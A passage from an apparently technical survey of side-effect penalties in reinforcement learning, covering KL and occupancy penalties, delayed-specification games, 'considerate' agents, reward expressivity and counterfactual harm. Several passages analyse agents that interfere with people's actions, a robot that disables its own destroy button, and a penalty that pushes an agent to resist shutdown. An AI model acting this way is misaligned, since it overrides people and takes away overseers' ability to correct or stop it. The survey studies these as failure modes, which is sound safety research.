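| Proxy, occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty performed best in all four environments, by a small margin in traffic and a large one in insulin dosing. However, choosing the best weight required the true reward, which a designer would not have. In traffic, reducing the chi-squared weight to a quarter of its best value changed the median from −1.15 to −54.35.

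This penalty cannot simply use inaction as its reference policy. The divergence is infinite if the agent does anything that the reference policy never does, and an inaction policy only waits. Comparing only states has the same problem, since the divergence is still infinite if the agent removes a vase that inaction would leave on the belt. Laidlaw and colleagues used reference policies that already did the task tolerably, such as an imitation of human drivers. Their penalty therefore discourages departures from normal conduct rather than from what would have happened without the agent.

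### The per-step penalty in language models

Developers of language models commonly penalize departures from a reference policy in reinforcement learning. The reference is usually an earlier version of the model, and the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old one's. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. For token yₜ after prompt x and earlier text y₍<ₜ₎, the charge is

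β · [ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score for the whole answer usually comes at the end, while this penalty is spread over the tokens.

The charge is easy to compute because both models can report the probability of a token that is already on the page. The designer needs no simulated baseline world and no discriminator. Like the stepwise baseline, it starts a new comparison from wherever the agent is now. The charge does depend on the agent's current policy, but only through its choice in the present state, so a modified Bellman equation still holds. The value of a state becomes

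V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / β )

with the sum over actions.

Small differences in implementation still matter. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave the correct gradient on average, and training was stable. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the loss gave a penalty gradient that averages zero, so the penalty added only noise, and training was often unstable. *ARMOR* (2026) describes long training runs that also reset the reference to the best model so far, so any change made before the reset is no longer penalized.

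The per-step penalty measures how unusual an action is, not its effects. If the reference policy is equally unlikely to knock over a vase and a cushion, both actions get the same penalty. Small changes in action can also add up to a large effect. In the insulin experiment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the reference policy, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

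Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general type can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small probability of permanently leaving a good state at each step, and the agent is twice as likely to leave. If the reference probability is 1% and γ is 0.99, the KL divergence in that state is only about 0.004 per step, but the agent spends a third less discounted time there than the reference policy does.

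For a model that only writes text, the action penalty and the occupancy penalty are equivalent under KL divergence. The text so far contains every earlier action, so two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this equivalence to fail for models that use tools or hold long conversations. When a model runs commands on a computer, the state includes the files on the disk, and a command's probability does not indicate how many files it will delete.

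## Dropping the baseline and rewarding the ability to serve later aims

All the methods so far compare the agent's actions, or their results, with those of some other policy. A more radical approach is to drop the comparison. If a broken vase matters because somebody may want the vase later, a designer can directly reward the agent for leaving the world fit for later aims. A room's usefulness depends on what is in it now, not on what would have happened under inaction, so the reward can be a function of the current state, which ordinary Q-learning can optimize.

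Krakovna and colleagues start from such a reward before they add a baseline run to it. In state s, it pays

(1 − γ) · β · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that future task i comes next and Vᵢ(s) is, as before, the value of starting it in s. An older proposal, to reward the agent for staying able to return to its starting state, is the special case with only that one possible next task.

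### An objective that arrives late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a similar reward from a model of why designers want one. In its delayed specification assistance game, a human and an AI assistant both see the state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function R. The assistant knows the probability distribution D from which R is drawn. The human gives no hints about R until a random time t, then reveals it in full. The assistant's actions don't affect t. The assistant is like a restaurant that has to prepare for a range of orders before any customer arrives.

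The game is a partially observable Markov decision process because the assistant cannot see R, which is part of the state. After the announcement, the assistant faces an ordinary Markov decision process and should follow an optimal policy for R. The remaining question is how it should act before the announcement.

Before the announcement, the assistant collects on average the mean reward R̄(s), which is the average of R(s) over D. At time t it is in some state sₜ, which is worth Vᴿ(sₜ) if the true reward is R. Write Vᴰ(s) for the average of Vᴿ(s) over D. The main theorem (which the paper states with a rescaled version of Vᴰ called POWER) is that the assistant should maximize

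E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗVᴰ(sₜ) ]

The mean reward stands in for the imperfect task reward, and Vᴰ measures how well the assistant could do at whatever the human turns out to want. Keeping options open is valuable because Vᴰ averages the best achievable result for each R. Suppose the human is equally likely to want the vase on the table or in the cupboard, and that putting it in the right place is worth 1. An intact vase is worth about 1 to an assistant that can wait to learn which the human wants, but only ½ to one that has to choose now.

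If the human has the same chance p of speaking up at every step, the assistant doesn't need a clock. The best policy before the announcement maximizes the reward

R̄(s) + p/(1 − p) · Vᴰ(s)

with discount factor (1 − p)γ. The discount factor shrinks because later steps matter only if the human is still silent. A designer who expects to correct the agent after about ten steps would set p = 0.1, which gives Vᴰ a weight of 1/9.

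Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, interprets this weight as the right value for the coefficient λ of a side-effect penalty. Turner adds that the weight grows without limit as p approaches 0, so an agent should be more cautious the later it expects correction. This is a slip, because the weight is p/(1 − p), which goes to 0. In this game, an agent that nobody will ever correct has no reason to keep other options open.

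The paper's remarks on hardness come from earlier work. Solving partially observable processes is in general PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. Ordinary Markov decision processes can be solved efficiently. Much of the difficulty usually comes from revising beliefs about the hidden part and acting partly to learn. Here the assistant's beliefs stay fixed until the announcement and then become certain, so with a constant p the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The reduction would fail if the human gave hints or the assistant could ask questions. Even with the reduction, the assistant must still compute Vᴰ, which requires the optimal values for every reward function in D.

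Turner and colleagues also give a version of the solution with a baseline, which subtracts from Vᴰ(s) its expected value in the state that a fixed policy, such as inaction, would have reached by the same step. This closely resembles attainable utility preservation, but the agent cannot influence the subtracted term, so subtracting it does not change which policy is optimal, as with the plain difference in the belt example. The game therefore supports rewarding ability, but not the absolute or truncated differences that make a baseline matter. They concede that the choice of baseline and summary function "remains more of an art than a science".

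### Two gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested whether the game's score identifies side effects by applying it to two agents in two small gridworlds. One agent maximized only its task reward, and the other used attainable utility preservation. The side effect is permanently pushing a crate into a corner in the gridworld Options, and bumping into a pacing person in Damage. The simulated human revealed the true reward at step 10. The table shows the score of the attainable utility agent minus that of the task-only agent.

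| True reward | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards, mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random rewards, median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 random rewards, share of positive differences | 78% | 49% |
| 1 for being at the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The negative of that reward | −2 | −20 |

The differences of 472 and 495 are close to 500, the total discounted value of losing 2 per step forever at a discount factor of 0.996. The last row is more informative because it shows that the cautious agent loses very little even if the human turns out to want the crate in the corner, since it can still push the crate there after step 10. On random rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 in each state, the cautious agent's advantage in Options is only about 6% of the highest possible value of 250. In Damage the advantage is close to zero, and Turner and colleagues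 do not know why.

The cautious agent in these tests has a stepwise baseline. The results therefore support the score as a measure of side effects, but nobody trained an agent on the baseline-free reward. The gridworlds also cannot distinguish between rather different objectives. Turner and colleagues tried a variant of attainable utility preservation that drops the absolute value and so penalizes the agent for gaining ability and rewards it for losing ability. This is the opposite of what follows from the game, yet the agent behaved the same way before the correction.

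### Counting other people's futures

Vᴰ measures what the assistant itself could achieve. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own ability may stop people from correcting it. The game assumes this cannot happen. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly observes that two earlier methods, the future task method and attainable utility preservation, protect the agent's own options, which are not necessarily options for anyone else.

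Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's futures into the reward instead. In their model, the agent finishes its task and then others use the same place, following fixed policies. At ordinary steps the agent receives α₁ · r(s, a, z), and at the step that ends its task it receives

α₁ · r(s, a, z) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(z)

Each V gives the return that some later user could expect from the final state z, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's task and the later users count. This reward is Markov. Without discounting, the baseline-free future task reward is the special case in which the later user is the agent itself. An agent that expects a negative final term may put off finishing forever. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward,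 and some policy is certain to finish.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version of the paper, tested the idea in a simulated kitchen and reported the numbers below. In each cell, the first number is the extra steps the agent took and the second is the extra steps the next cook needed, with ∞ if the next cook could not finish.

| Agent's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
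|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Own task and own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Own task and next cook's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, the agent has to close the fridge so that the remaining food does not spoil, and considering its own future is enough to make it do so. But if it considers only its own future, it cleans the kitchen without disinfecting it even when the next cook has a peanut allergy that the agent lacks, and a tall agent leaves the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook can't reach it. In the cookie case, the agent turns on an oven it does not need to save the next cook two steps, which a penalty on absolute differences would discourage. However, the agent in these tests knew exactly what the next cook wanted and could do. Alamdari and colleagues say that they have not addressed how to obtain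 realistic value functions for other people.

### Preventing losses the agent did not cause

The main objection is that an agent rewarded for a useful world gains by stopping anything that would make it less useful, including things it should not interfere with. A two-state example from Krakovna and colleagues shows exactly when this happens. The agent can stay in x₀ or let the world move permanently to x₁. Let x₀ be the state in which the sushi is still on the belt, and x₁ the state in which the person has eaten it.

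From x₀, the goal x₀ has value 1 and the goal x₁, one step away, has value γ. From x₁, the goal x₁ has value 1 and the goal x₀ has value 0. Both policies start in x₀ and earn the same there at first. From the next step on, their discounted totals are

interfering: γβ · [ F(0) + γF(1) ]

standing back: γβ · F(1)

The agent gets more reward by interfering exactly when F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.9, β = 1, F(0) = 0.2 and F(1) = 0.8, it gets 0.828 for interfering and 0.72 for standing back. It therefore keeps the sushi from the person, even though a later task is four times as likely to need the sushi eaten as uneaten. This happens because interfering delays x₁ by only one step, while standing back makes x₀ permanently unreachable. As γ approaches 1, the delay stops mattering, and the agent interferes unless F(0) is almost zero.

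The problem is milder in the delayed specification game. Suppose that with probability F(0) the true reward is 1 per step in x₀, and with probability F(1) it is 1 per step in x₁. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the assistant stays in x₀ if F(0) is more than about 0.53 times F(1). The threshold is higher here because the assistant also receives the mean reward while it waits, but it still interferes when the two goals are equally likely.

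A defender of the game can reply that keeping the sushi is not a mistake, because it maximizes the human's expected reward if D is right. The fault would then lie in choosing a D that includes every state as a plausible goal and doesn't account for the person reaching for the dish. This reply has some merit, but it requires the designer to specify which outcomes people are likely to want, which is much of the work that a side-effect penalty was meant to save. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that D is hard to specify and suggest that existing penalties may work because they are not very sensitive to it.

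### Counting the people whose acts the agent would block

Alamdari and colleagues have a more direct reply, which is to include the person at the belt among those whose returns count. The kitchen formula covers only people who act after the agent has finished, but a preprint of *Be Considerate* extends it to people who act at the same time, by adding a weighted share of their rewards at every step. Suppose the person gets a reward u for eating, with caring coefficient α. The agent then stands back if

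αu > β · [ F(0) − (1 − γ)F(1) ]

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.12β, so even a modest interest in lunch is enough to keep the agent from interfering with the sushi. The agent still prevents events that nobody wants, such as a vase falling off a belt. This counts as interference under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, but Alamdari and colleagues would not object, since they count only effects that harm somebody.

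The reply is weaker when people's interests conflict. Another formulation compares the final state with the starting state and gives no credit for improvements, but this brings back the baseline that encourages interference most. Giving weight to a person's interests also doesn't guarantee that the agent leaves that person alone. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example in which the shortest way to an exit runs through Alice's flowers, and she loses 20 whenever somebody walks on them. The agent gives Bob the same weight as itself. If Alice's weight is 1, the agent walks around the garden. If her weight is 10, her loss counts as 200, and the agent gives up 50 to build a fence that forces Bob to take the long way too.

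In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) limit such trade-offs. They score each person's power by how many possible goals that person can attain, and how reliably, so the agent doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. They then combine the scores in a way that favours the least powerful. With their inequality parameter set to 2, no gain to three people who each had one choice between two options can make up for taking away another person's last such choice. The objective needs no baseline, and for one setting of its parameters it satisfies a Bellman equation.

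Even so, this objective can lead the agent to override the person it serves. In one toy model, a robot helps a person attain more goals, and the person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. Destroying the robot is one of the goals the objective counts. For most parameter values, the robot leaves the pause button working unless a pause is too likely or too harmful, but it disables the destroy button because losing the robot would permanently reduce the person's ability to attain other goals.

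Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant affects people its objective leaves out. Their assistant moves boxes in a gridworld to increase one user's empowerment, which measures how much the user's actions influence later states. Depending on the conditions, it reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts. The rate depended heavily on what the assistant was trained to maximize, even in the same layouts, and did not always rise with the assistant's abilities. Yang and colleagues had to compare the assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, to decide whether it had harmed the bystander.

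## The view that some of these aims cannot be written as a reward

Every remedy so far gives the agent a number to maximize, usually an ordinary reward. Several theoretical papers argue that some aims cannot be written as a reward, and one gives side-effect avoidance as an example. How far the argument applies to baseline penalties depends on what it means for a reward to express an aim and on what the proofs hold fixed.

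### Making one policy optimal, or ranking them all

A reward can express a task by making the desired policy optimal or by meeting the much stronger requirement of ranking all policies in the order the designer prefers. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses both meanings and mostly uses the stronger one.

A stationary, deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A designer can easily make such a policy optimal by giving a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other. For some sets of policies, however, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose the rule is "always go in the same direction". If a Markov reward makes always going left and always going right both optimal, it also makes it optimal to go left in some states and right in others, which breaks the rule. A Markov reward also cannot make playing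 rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

The reward of 0 and −1 is of little use in practice, because the designer must already know the desired policy to write it. It can also rank the other policies badly. Suppose the desired route leads around a vase. An agent that takes five harmless wrong steps loses 5, while an agent that takes one wrong step through the vase loses only 1. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger requirement because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies sensibly.

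*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks and environments no Markov reward gives the right ranking. It also gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a suitable reward exists and constructing one if it does. Some of the failures are of little practical interest. In a counterexample discussed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the designer wants one policy to have a higher value than another, but the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches.

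The belt penalty with the initial-inaction baseline and the absolute difference fails even the weaker requirement. Its optimal policy is not stationary, because the best action beside the rescued vase changes during the episode.

### Tasks about what the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate introduce a class of tasks they call modal. Success at a modal task depends on what is possible along the agent's path as well as on what happens. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep the ability to return but not to use it.

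A modal reward function R◇(s, a, p) takes a state s, an action a and the whole transition function p, and returns a real number. It may depend on p in any way. Skalse and Abate compare it with an ordinary reward r(s, a) in three definitions:

- r is contingently equivalent to R◇ for a given p if both rank all policies in the same order under p.
- r is robustly equivalent to R◇ if they do so under every p.
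- R◇ is vacuous if a single ordinary reward ranks policies as R◇ does under every p.

The theorem shows that for any modal reward and any p, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to the modal reward. It also shows that no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to a modal reward unless the modal reward is vacuous.

Both parts have very short proofs. The first follows from setting r(s, a) = R◇(s, a, p). The second is true by definition, since a vacuous modal reward is one that has a robustly equivalent ordinary reward. Showing that a particular task is not vacuous takes more work.

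A small example shows that an ordinary reward cannot capture the ability to return. An agent in a hall can stay there or walk into a storeroom. In one building the storeroom door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the agent. The modal reward is ½ for walking in, minus 1 if the agent cannot get back. An agent that walks in at once and stays there earns ½ in the first building and −½ in the second, while an agent that stays in the hall earns 0 in both. The modal reward therefore ranks walking in above staying in the first building and below it in the second. But each policy produces the same states and actions in both buildings, so an ordinary reward must rank the two policies the same way in both.

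Reachability penalties are modal in this sense, because whether a state is reachable depends on what the agent could do under p. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the expected penalty depends only on s, a and p, so it fits the definition. With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty also depends on the baseline state, so it fits only if the baseline run is included in the state. Dependence on history and dependence on the transition function are separate obstacles, and a penalty can have either or both.

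Skalse and Abate argue that contingent equivalence is not enough. To write the ordinary reward for "always be able to return", a designer would have to list every state from which the start is reachable, but reinforcement learning is meant for pursuing tasks in environments that nobody has mapped. The objection is fair when a designer writes the reward values by hand, but weaker when an agent learns them, and Skalse and Abate sketch how an agent could do this.

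In Skalse and Abate's sketch, an affordance is an auxiliary reward paired with its own discount factor. The agent keeps one table of Q-values for each affordance and another for the main task. The main reward may depend continuously on the affordances' optimal values in the current and next states, and it converges as the affordance tables do. The same is true of attainable utility preservation, although that method also uses the value of doing nothing. Skalse and Abate have not implemented the general version, but they expect a convergence proof to be straightforward for agents that use tables.

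To preserve the agent's ability to return to the start state, Skalse and Abate suggest multiplying the task reward by tanh(V(z)), where V(z) is the value, in the next state z, of an affordance that gives a reward of 1 for entering the start state. If the agent cannot return, V(z) is 0 and the agent gets no reward. This works when task rewards are positive. But if the task gives a reward of −1 per step, an agent that cuts off its way back raises its reward to 0, so it has a reason to get trapped. Subtracting a penalty instead of multiplying avoids this problem.

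### How much more other objectives can express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective. In the paper, one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. Three of the 17 matter most for side-effect penalties.

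Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, since a machine with one state is a Markov reward. But their scores are continuous, so a tiny change in the policy can change the score only by a tiny amount. Suppose an agent in a task that never ends has a probability ε of breaking a vase at each step. The vase survives forever if ε is 0, but is certain to break eventually if ε is any higher. A designer who cares only whether the vase ever breaks wants the score to drop sharply as soon as ε rises above 0. No reward machine can produce this drop, because discounting gives a breakage in the distant future almost no weight. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the vase never breaks", can produce it.

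Regularized objectives subtract a function of the policy's action probabilities from the reward at each step. Reward machines and regularized objectives can each express some rankings of policies that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues define regularized objectives with the same function in every state. Their definition therefore covers a bonus for acting randomly, but it covers the per-step penalty that language models receive for departing from a reference policy only if that policy has the same action probabilities in every state.

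An arbitrary function from policies to real numbers can express everything in both of these classes, and also any penalty that compares whole rollouts or distributions. If policies are stationary, an arbitrary function of the occupancy measure can too. This fails for policies that remember the past, because a reward machine can give different totals to two such policies with the same occupancy measure. An agent that tracks a baseline run follows a policy of this kind in the original environment, so the result for stationary policies overstates what functions of the occupancy measure can express here.

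Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. They prove the results about expressive power but did not study how hard each formalism is to optimize, saying only that they suspect the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Their conclusion fits the experience with side-effect penalties, where a penalty based on the distance between distributions can express more than a sum of individual penalties but cannot be optimized with plain Q-learning.

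### Requirements that relate several runs

Checking "the vase never breaks" requires looking at only one run at a time, but checking "the vase breaks only if it would have broken under inaction" requires comparing two. Computer scientists call requirements of this second kind hyperproperties, and any requirement that compares a run with a baseline run is one. HyperLTL, a language for writing them, adds phrases such as "for every run" and "there is a run" to linear temporal logic.

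*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) turns a HyperLTL formula into a reward. Its motivating example has two rescuers at a fire, a firefighter and a medic. For every path the firefighter can take, there must be a path for the medic that saves the victims, stays within two cells of the firefighter and never enters a burning cell.

1. Replace each "there is a run" with a function that produces the run from the earlier ones. The medic's path becomes a response to the firefighter's. Logicians call this Skolemization.
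2. Score how well the runs satisfy the formula. A condition f < c scores c − f, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, "always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" takes the highest.
3. Combine the runs step by step into one joint run, and use its score so far as the reward for a standard learning algorithm.

On the belt, a designer could require that the real and baseline vases always match, or |v − v′| < ½. The score is ½ while they match and −½ once they differ. If the agent lifts the vase off and waits, the score falls to −½ at t = 3 and stays there even if the agent later smashes the vase, so smashing it late no longer helps. (Smashing it at exactly t = 3 still avoids any deviation.)

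The score therefore depends on the worst moment so far. Hsu and colleagues write their reward as a function of the current joint state and action, but this isn't generally correct, because for an "always" formula the state must also include a variable that stores the lowest score so far.

Baselines add another difficulty. HypRL learns a policy for every run in the formula, so it could satisfy "the vase breaks only if the baseline vase breaks" by learning to break both vases. To prevent this, a designer would have to fix the baseline policy to do nothing. The task is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the baseline run included in the state, and HypRL contributes only a way to generate the reward from a formula.

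In Hsu and colleagues' main safety experiment, two agents had to reach their goals in a grid without colliding. None of their experiments tested side effects. They compared HypRL, CQ-learning (a version of Q-learning for several agents), and CQ-learning with a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The table shows average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | CQ-learning | With a shield | With HypRL |
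|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.58 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.46 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.90 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 11.99 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.50 steps, 0 collisions | 12.48 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.28 steps, 0.2 collisions | 33.46 steps, 0 collisions | 23.20 steps, 0 collisions |

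HypRL found the shortest routes on three of the four maps. On two of those three, it averaged more collisions than plain learning, but the differences are within the margin of error. In the fire example on a 3×3 grid, agents trained with HypRL took about 144 steps to rescue the victims, compared with 787 for agents with a hand-written reward. On a 5×5 grid, they took about 8,058 steps, while the agents with the hand-written reward had not finished after 10,000. These results suggest that rewards derived from a formula can work better than a designer's guesses when agents depend on one another. They are weaker evidence that HypRL enforces a safety requirement, because the shield prevented collisions better on every map where HypRL had any.

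### Objectives that see only what happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Counterfactual harm*. They start with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it.

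They define harm relative to a default action, here no treatment:

h = E[ max( U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome), 0 ) ]

U is the patient's utility, and the expectation is taken over what would have happened under the default action, given what actually happened. This is the truncated difference with a default action as the baseline. Benefit is the same quantity with the two utilities exchanged. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. The baseline dropped out of the plain difference in the belt example in a similar way.

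Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the expected value of a fixed function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the actual outcome. Ordinary discounted reward is an example. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theorem is that for any factual objective, the way outcomes depend on actions can change so that a policy that maximizes the objective is strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

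In the treatment example, suppose a designer notices the problem and adds a penalty to J for deaths after treatment 2. The agent now chooses treatment 1. Then the treatments' effects change, so that treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. The recovery rates are the same as before, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. Retraining can't help because the data on actions and outcomes are exactly the same.

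The theorem has several assumptions. It concerns one agent taking one action, with no hidden common causes of action and outcome. The utility must also depend on outcomes: for any two of three actions, one of them the default, the best outcome of each must be better than the worst outcome of the other. The theorem promises only that some harmful change exists, not that it is likely. As stated, it also overlooks an objective that rewards nothing but the default action, which can never be harmful relative to itself. (An agent that always does nothing is not much use, so this exception offers little comfort.)

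Richens and colleagues also give a less artificial case. They modelled the effects of different doses of the drug aripiprazole and considered an objective that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected improvement. This objective initially favours lower, less harmful doses. But if outcomes come to vary widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses, the dose it selects is both less effective and more harmful than the dose that maximizes expected improvement.

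Their remedy is to maximize U − λh, which they prove is never strictly harmful for any λ above 0. Computing h requires a causal model that gives what would have happened to the same patient under the default action. They assume this model is known, but note that one can calculate an upper limit on the harm without it.

### What a larger state can and cannot repair

The results about Markov rewards hold the environment's states and dynamics fixed, so they do not apply once a baseline run or a reward machine is added to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that the limits in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* concern rewards that are Markov in the environment's original state space. Skalse and Abate's proof that most combinations of several objectives have no equivalent single reward also keeps the states, actions and transitions the same.

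The reply succeeds for history-dependent penalties. The belt penalty needs only the baseline state, and "always go in the same direction" needs only a memory of the first direction. Hsu and colleagues note that hyperproperties that use only "for all runs", without "there is a run", also reduce to ordinary properties of a combined process.

A larger state does not answer the theorem about modal tasks, because watching a simulated baseline agent stand in the hall doesn't reveal whether the storeroom door locks. A reply that works is that a side-effect penalty is a procedure for computing penalty amounts from a model or from learned values, so the amounts can differ between the building with the ordinary door and the building with the lock. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a suitable reward for each environment separately. Skalse and Abate list relative reachability and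 attainable utility preservation among the algorithms that already solve some modal tasks. The theorem does rule out carrying the computed amounts from one environment to another. An agent that freezes its auxiliary values after training, as in the 2020 experiments by Turner and colleagues, has penalty amounts only for the environment it trained in.

For distances between distributions, the reply works only under the weaker meaning of "express". In the earlier coin example, an agent that sets heads half the time at random should receive no penalty. Suppose the agent can see a simulated baseline coin and is penalized 1 for each mismatch. Its best policy is to copy that coin, which also produces heads half the time, so the reward makes a suitable policy optimal. But an agent that ignores the simulated coin and chooses at random receives an average penalty of ½, although its distribution is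 just as good, so the reward still ranks policies incorrectly. The continuity limit also remains, because no finite memory changes how discounting treats a small chance of breakage in an endless task.

The harm theorem holds up best, because it concerns what can be learned from the data rather than which variables the state contains. A penalty computed from a causal model is exempt from the theorem only as long as the model stays correct. Once the designer freezes the model, h becomes a fixed function of the action, context and outcome, so the objective U − λh is factual and the theorem applies to it again.

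Updating the penalty from experience is enough in a deterministic, fully observed environment, because the agent can try the default action from the same state and see what it would have led to. In a random environment, updating may not be enough. An attainable utility agent with an auxiliary reward for the patient's survival would learn a value of 0.8 for either treatment and 0.5 for doing nothing, so it would penalize both treatments by 0.3, however many patients it had seen.

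## Whether the cheaper penalties still punish what they were meant to punish

The stepwise inaction baseline needs no memory beyond the current state, whereas initial inaction needs a clock, a reward machine or a simulated baseline run. This simplicity is useful only if the stepwise penalty still discourages the side effects that people care about. In the first gridworld comparison, it discouraged them better than the alternatives did. Most objections to it involve situations that those gridworlds left out, such as a task in which the agent has to clean up after itself.

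### Damage the agent could still prevent

Krakovna and colleagues give the simplest example in their 2020 paper. An agent's task is to go to the store, so it has to open the front door. If the door stays open, wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Suppose the wind breaks the vase one step after the door opens, closing the door takes one step, the deviation measure records only whether the vase is intact, and γ is 0.9. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized when it opens the door. In the rollout from outside the open door, the vase is intact now and broken from the next step on, so the rollout value is 1 − γ, or 0.1. In the rollout from inside the house, the vase stays intact and the value is 1, so the penalty is 0.9β.

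At the next step, the default has changed because the vase would now break if the agent stood still. An agent that walks on to the store therefore does no worse than the default and receives no further penalty. Closing the door departs from the default, so the absolute difference adds a further penalty of β. The truncated difference adds no penalty, and the agent loses only the time it takes to close the door. The table lists the penalties in units of β.

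| Baseline and behaviour | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, leave the door open | 0.9 | 0 | already at the store |
| Stepwise, close the door, absolute difference | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise, close the door, truncated difference | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial inaction, leave the door open | 0 | 1 | already at the store |
| Initial inaction, close the door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first stepwise penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards, so it can only discourage the agent from going out. The initial inaction baseline compares the house with one that the agent never left, where the vase is whole, so the agent receives a penalty of β only if it leaves the door open.

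The single-step version of attainable utility preservation does even worse here. Suppose its one auxiliary reward is for an intact vase. Opening the door incurs no penalty, because an agent that wanted the vase intact could still close the door on its next move. One step later, the vase is lost whether the agent waits or walks on, so walking on incurs no penalty either. Only closing the door changes the auxiliary value relative to waiting, so the agent is penalized only if it protects the vase.

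Vika's post on baselines adds an example in which the default outcome is much worse than a broken vase. A car has to accelerate to get from A to B along a straight road, and it then keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The inaction rollout predicts the collision, so the agent is penalized when it accelerates. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent is not penalized for running the light and would probably be penalized for stopping. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to brake because it compares the outcome with one in which the car never left A.

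Braking at the light is a form of offsetting because it undoes the agent's own acceleration. A baseline that removes every incentive to offset therefore also removes the incentive to brake.

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2017 paper on low impact, commented that the example shows why a penalty must take into account what effects mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo both effects, and that the deviation measure should penalize the pedestrian's death more because it removes more options than the pigeon's flight. Krakovna seems right about the baseline, but this is a demanding requirement for the deviation measure. Turner noted in the same discussion that a measure of the agent's own options would not register a vase broken on the other side of the planet.

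Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether the agent could compare each outcome with the current state instead of with inaction. This comparison is also Markov and handles both examples, because a broken vase or a dead pedestrian is a bigger change than a closed door or a stopped car. Turner liked the idea but saw a serious flaw. A running agent that could avoid being switched off would lose most of its options by allowing a shutdown, so the penalty would push it to resist. The comparison also brings back the incentive to interfere, since a person eating sushi changes the current state too.

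### Undoing the task itself

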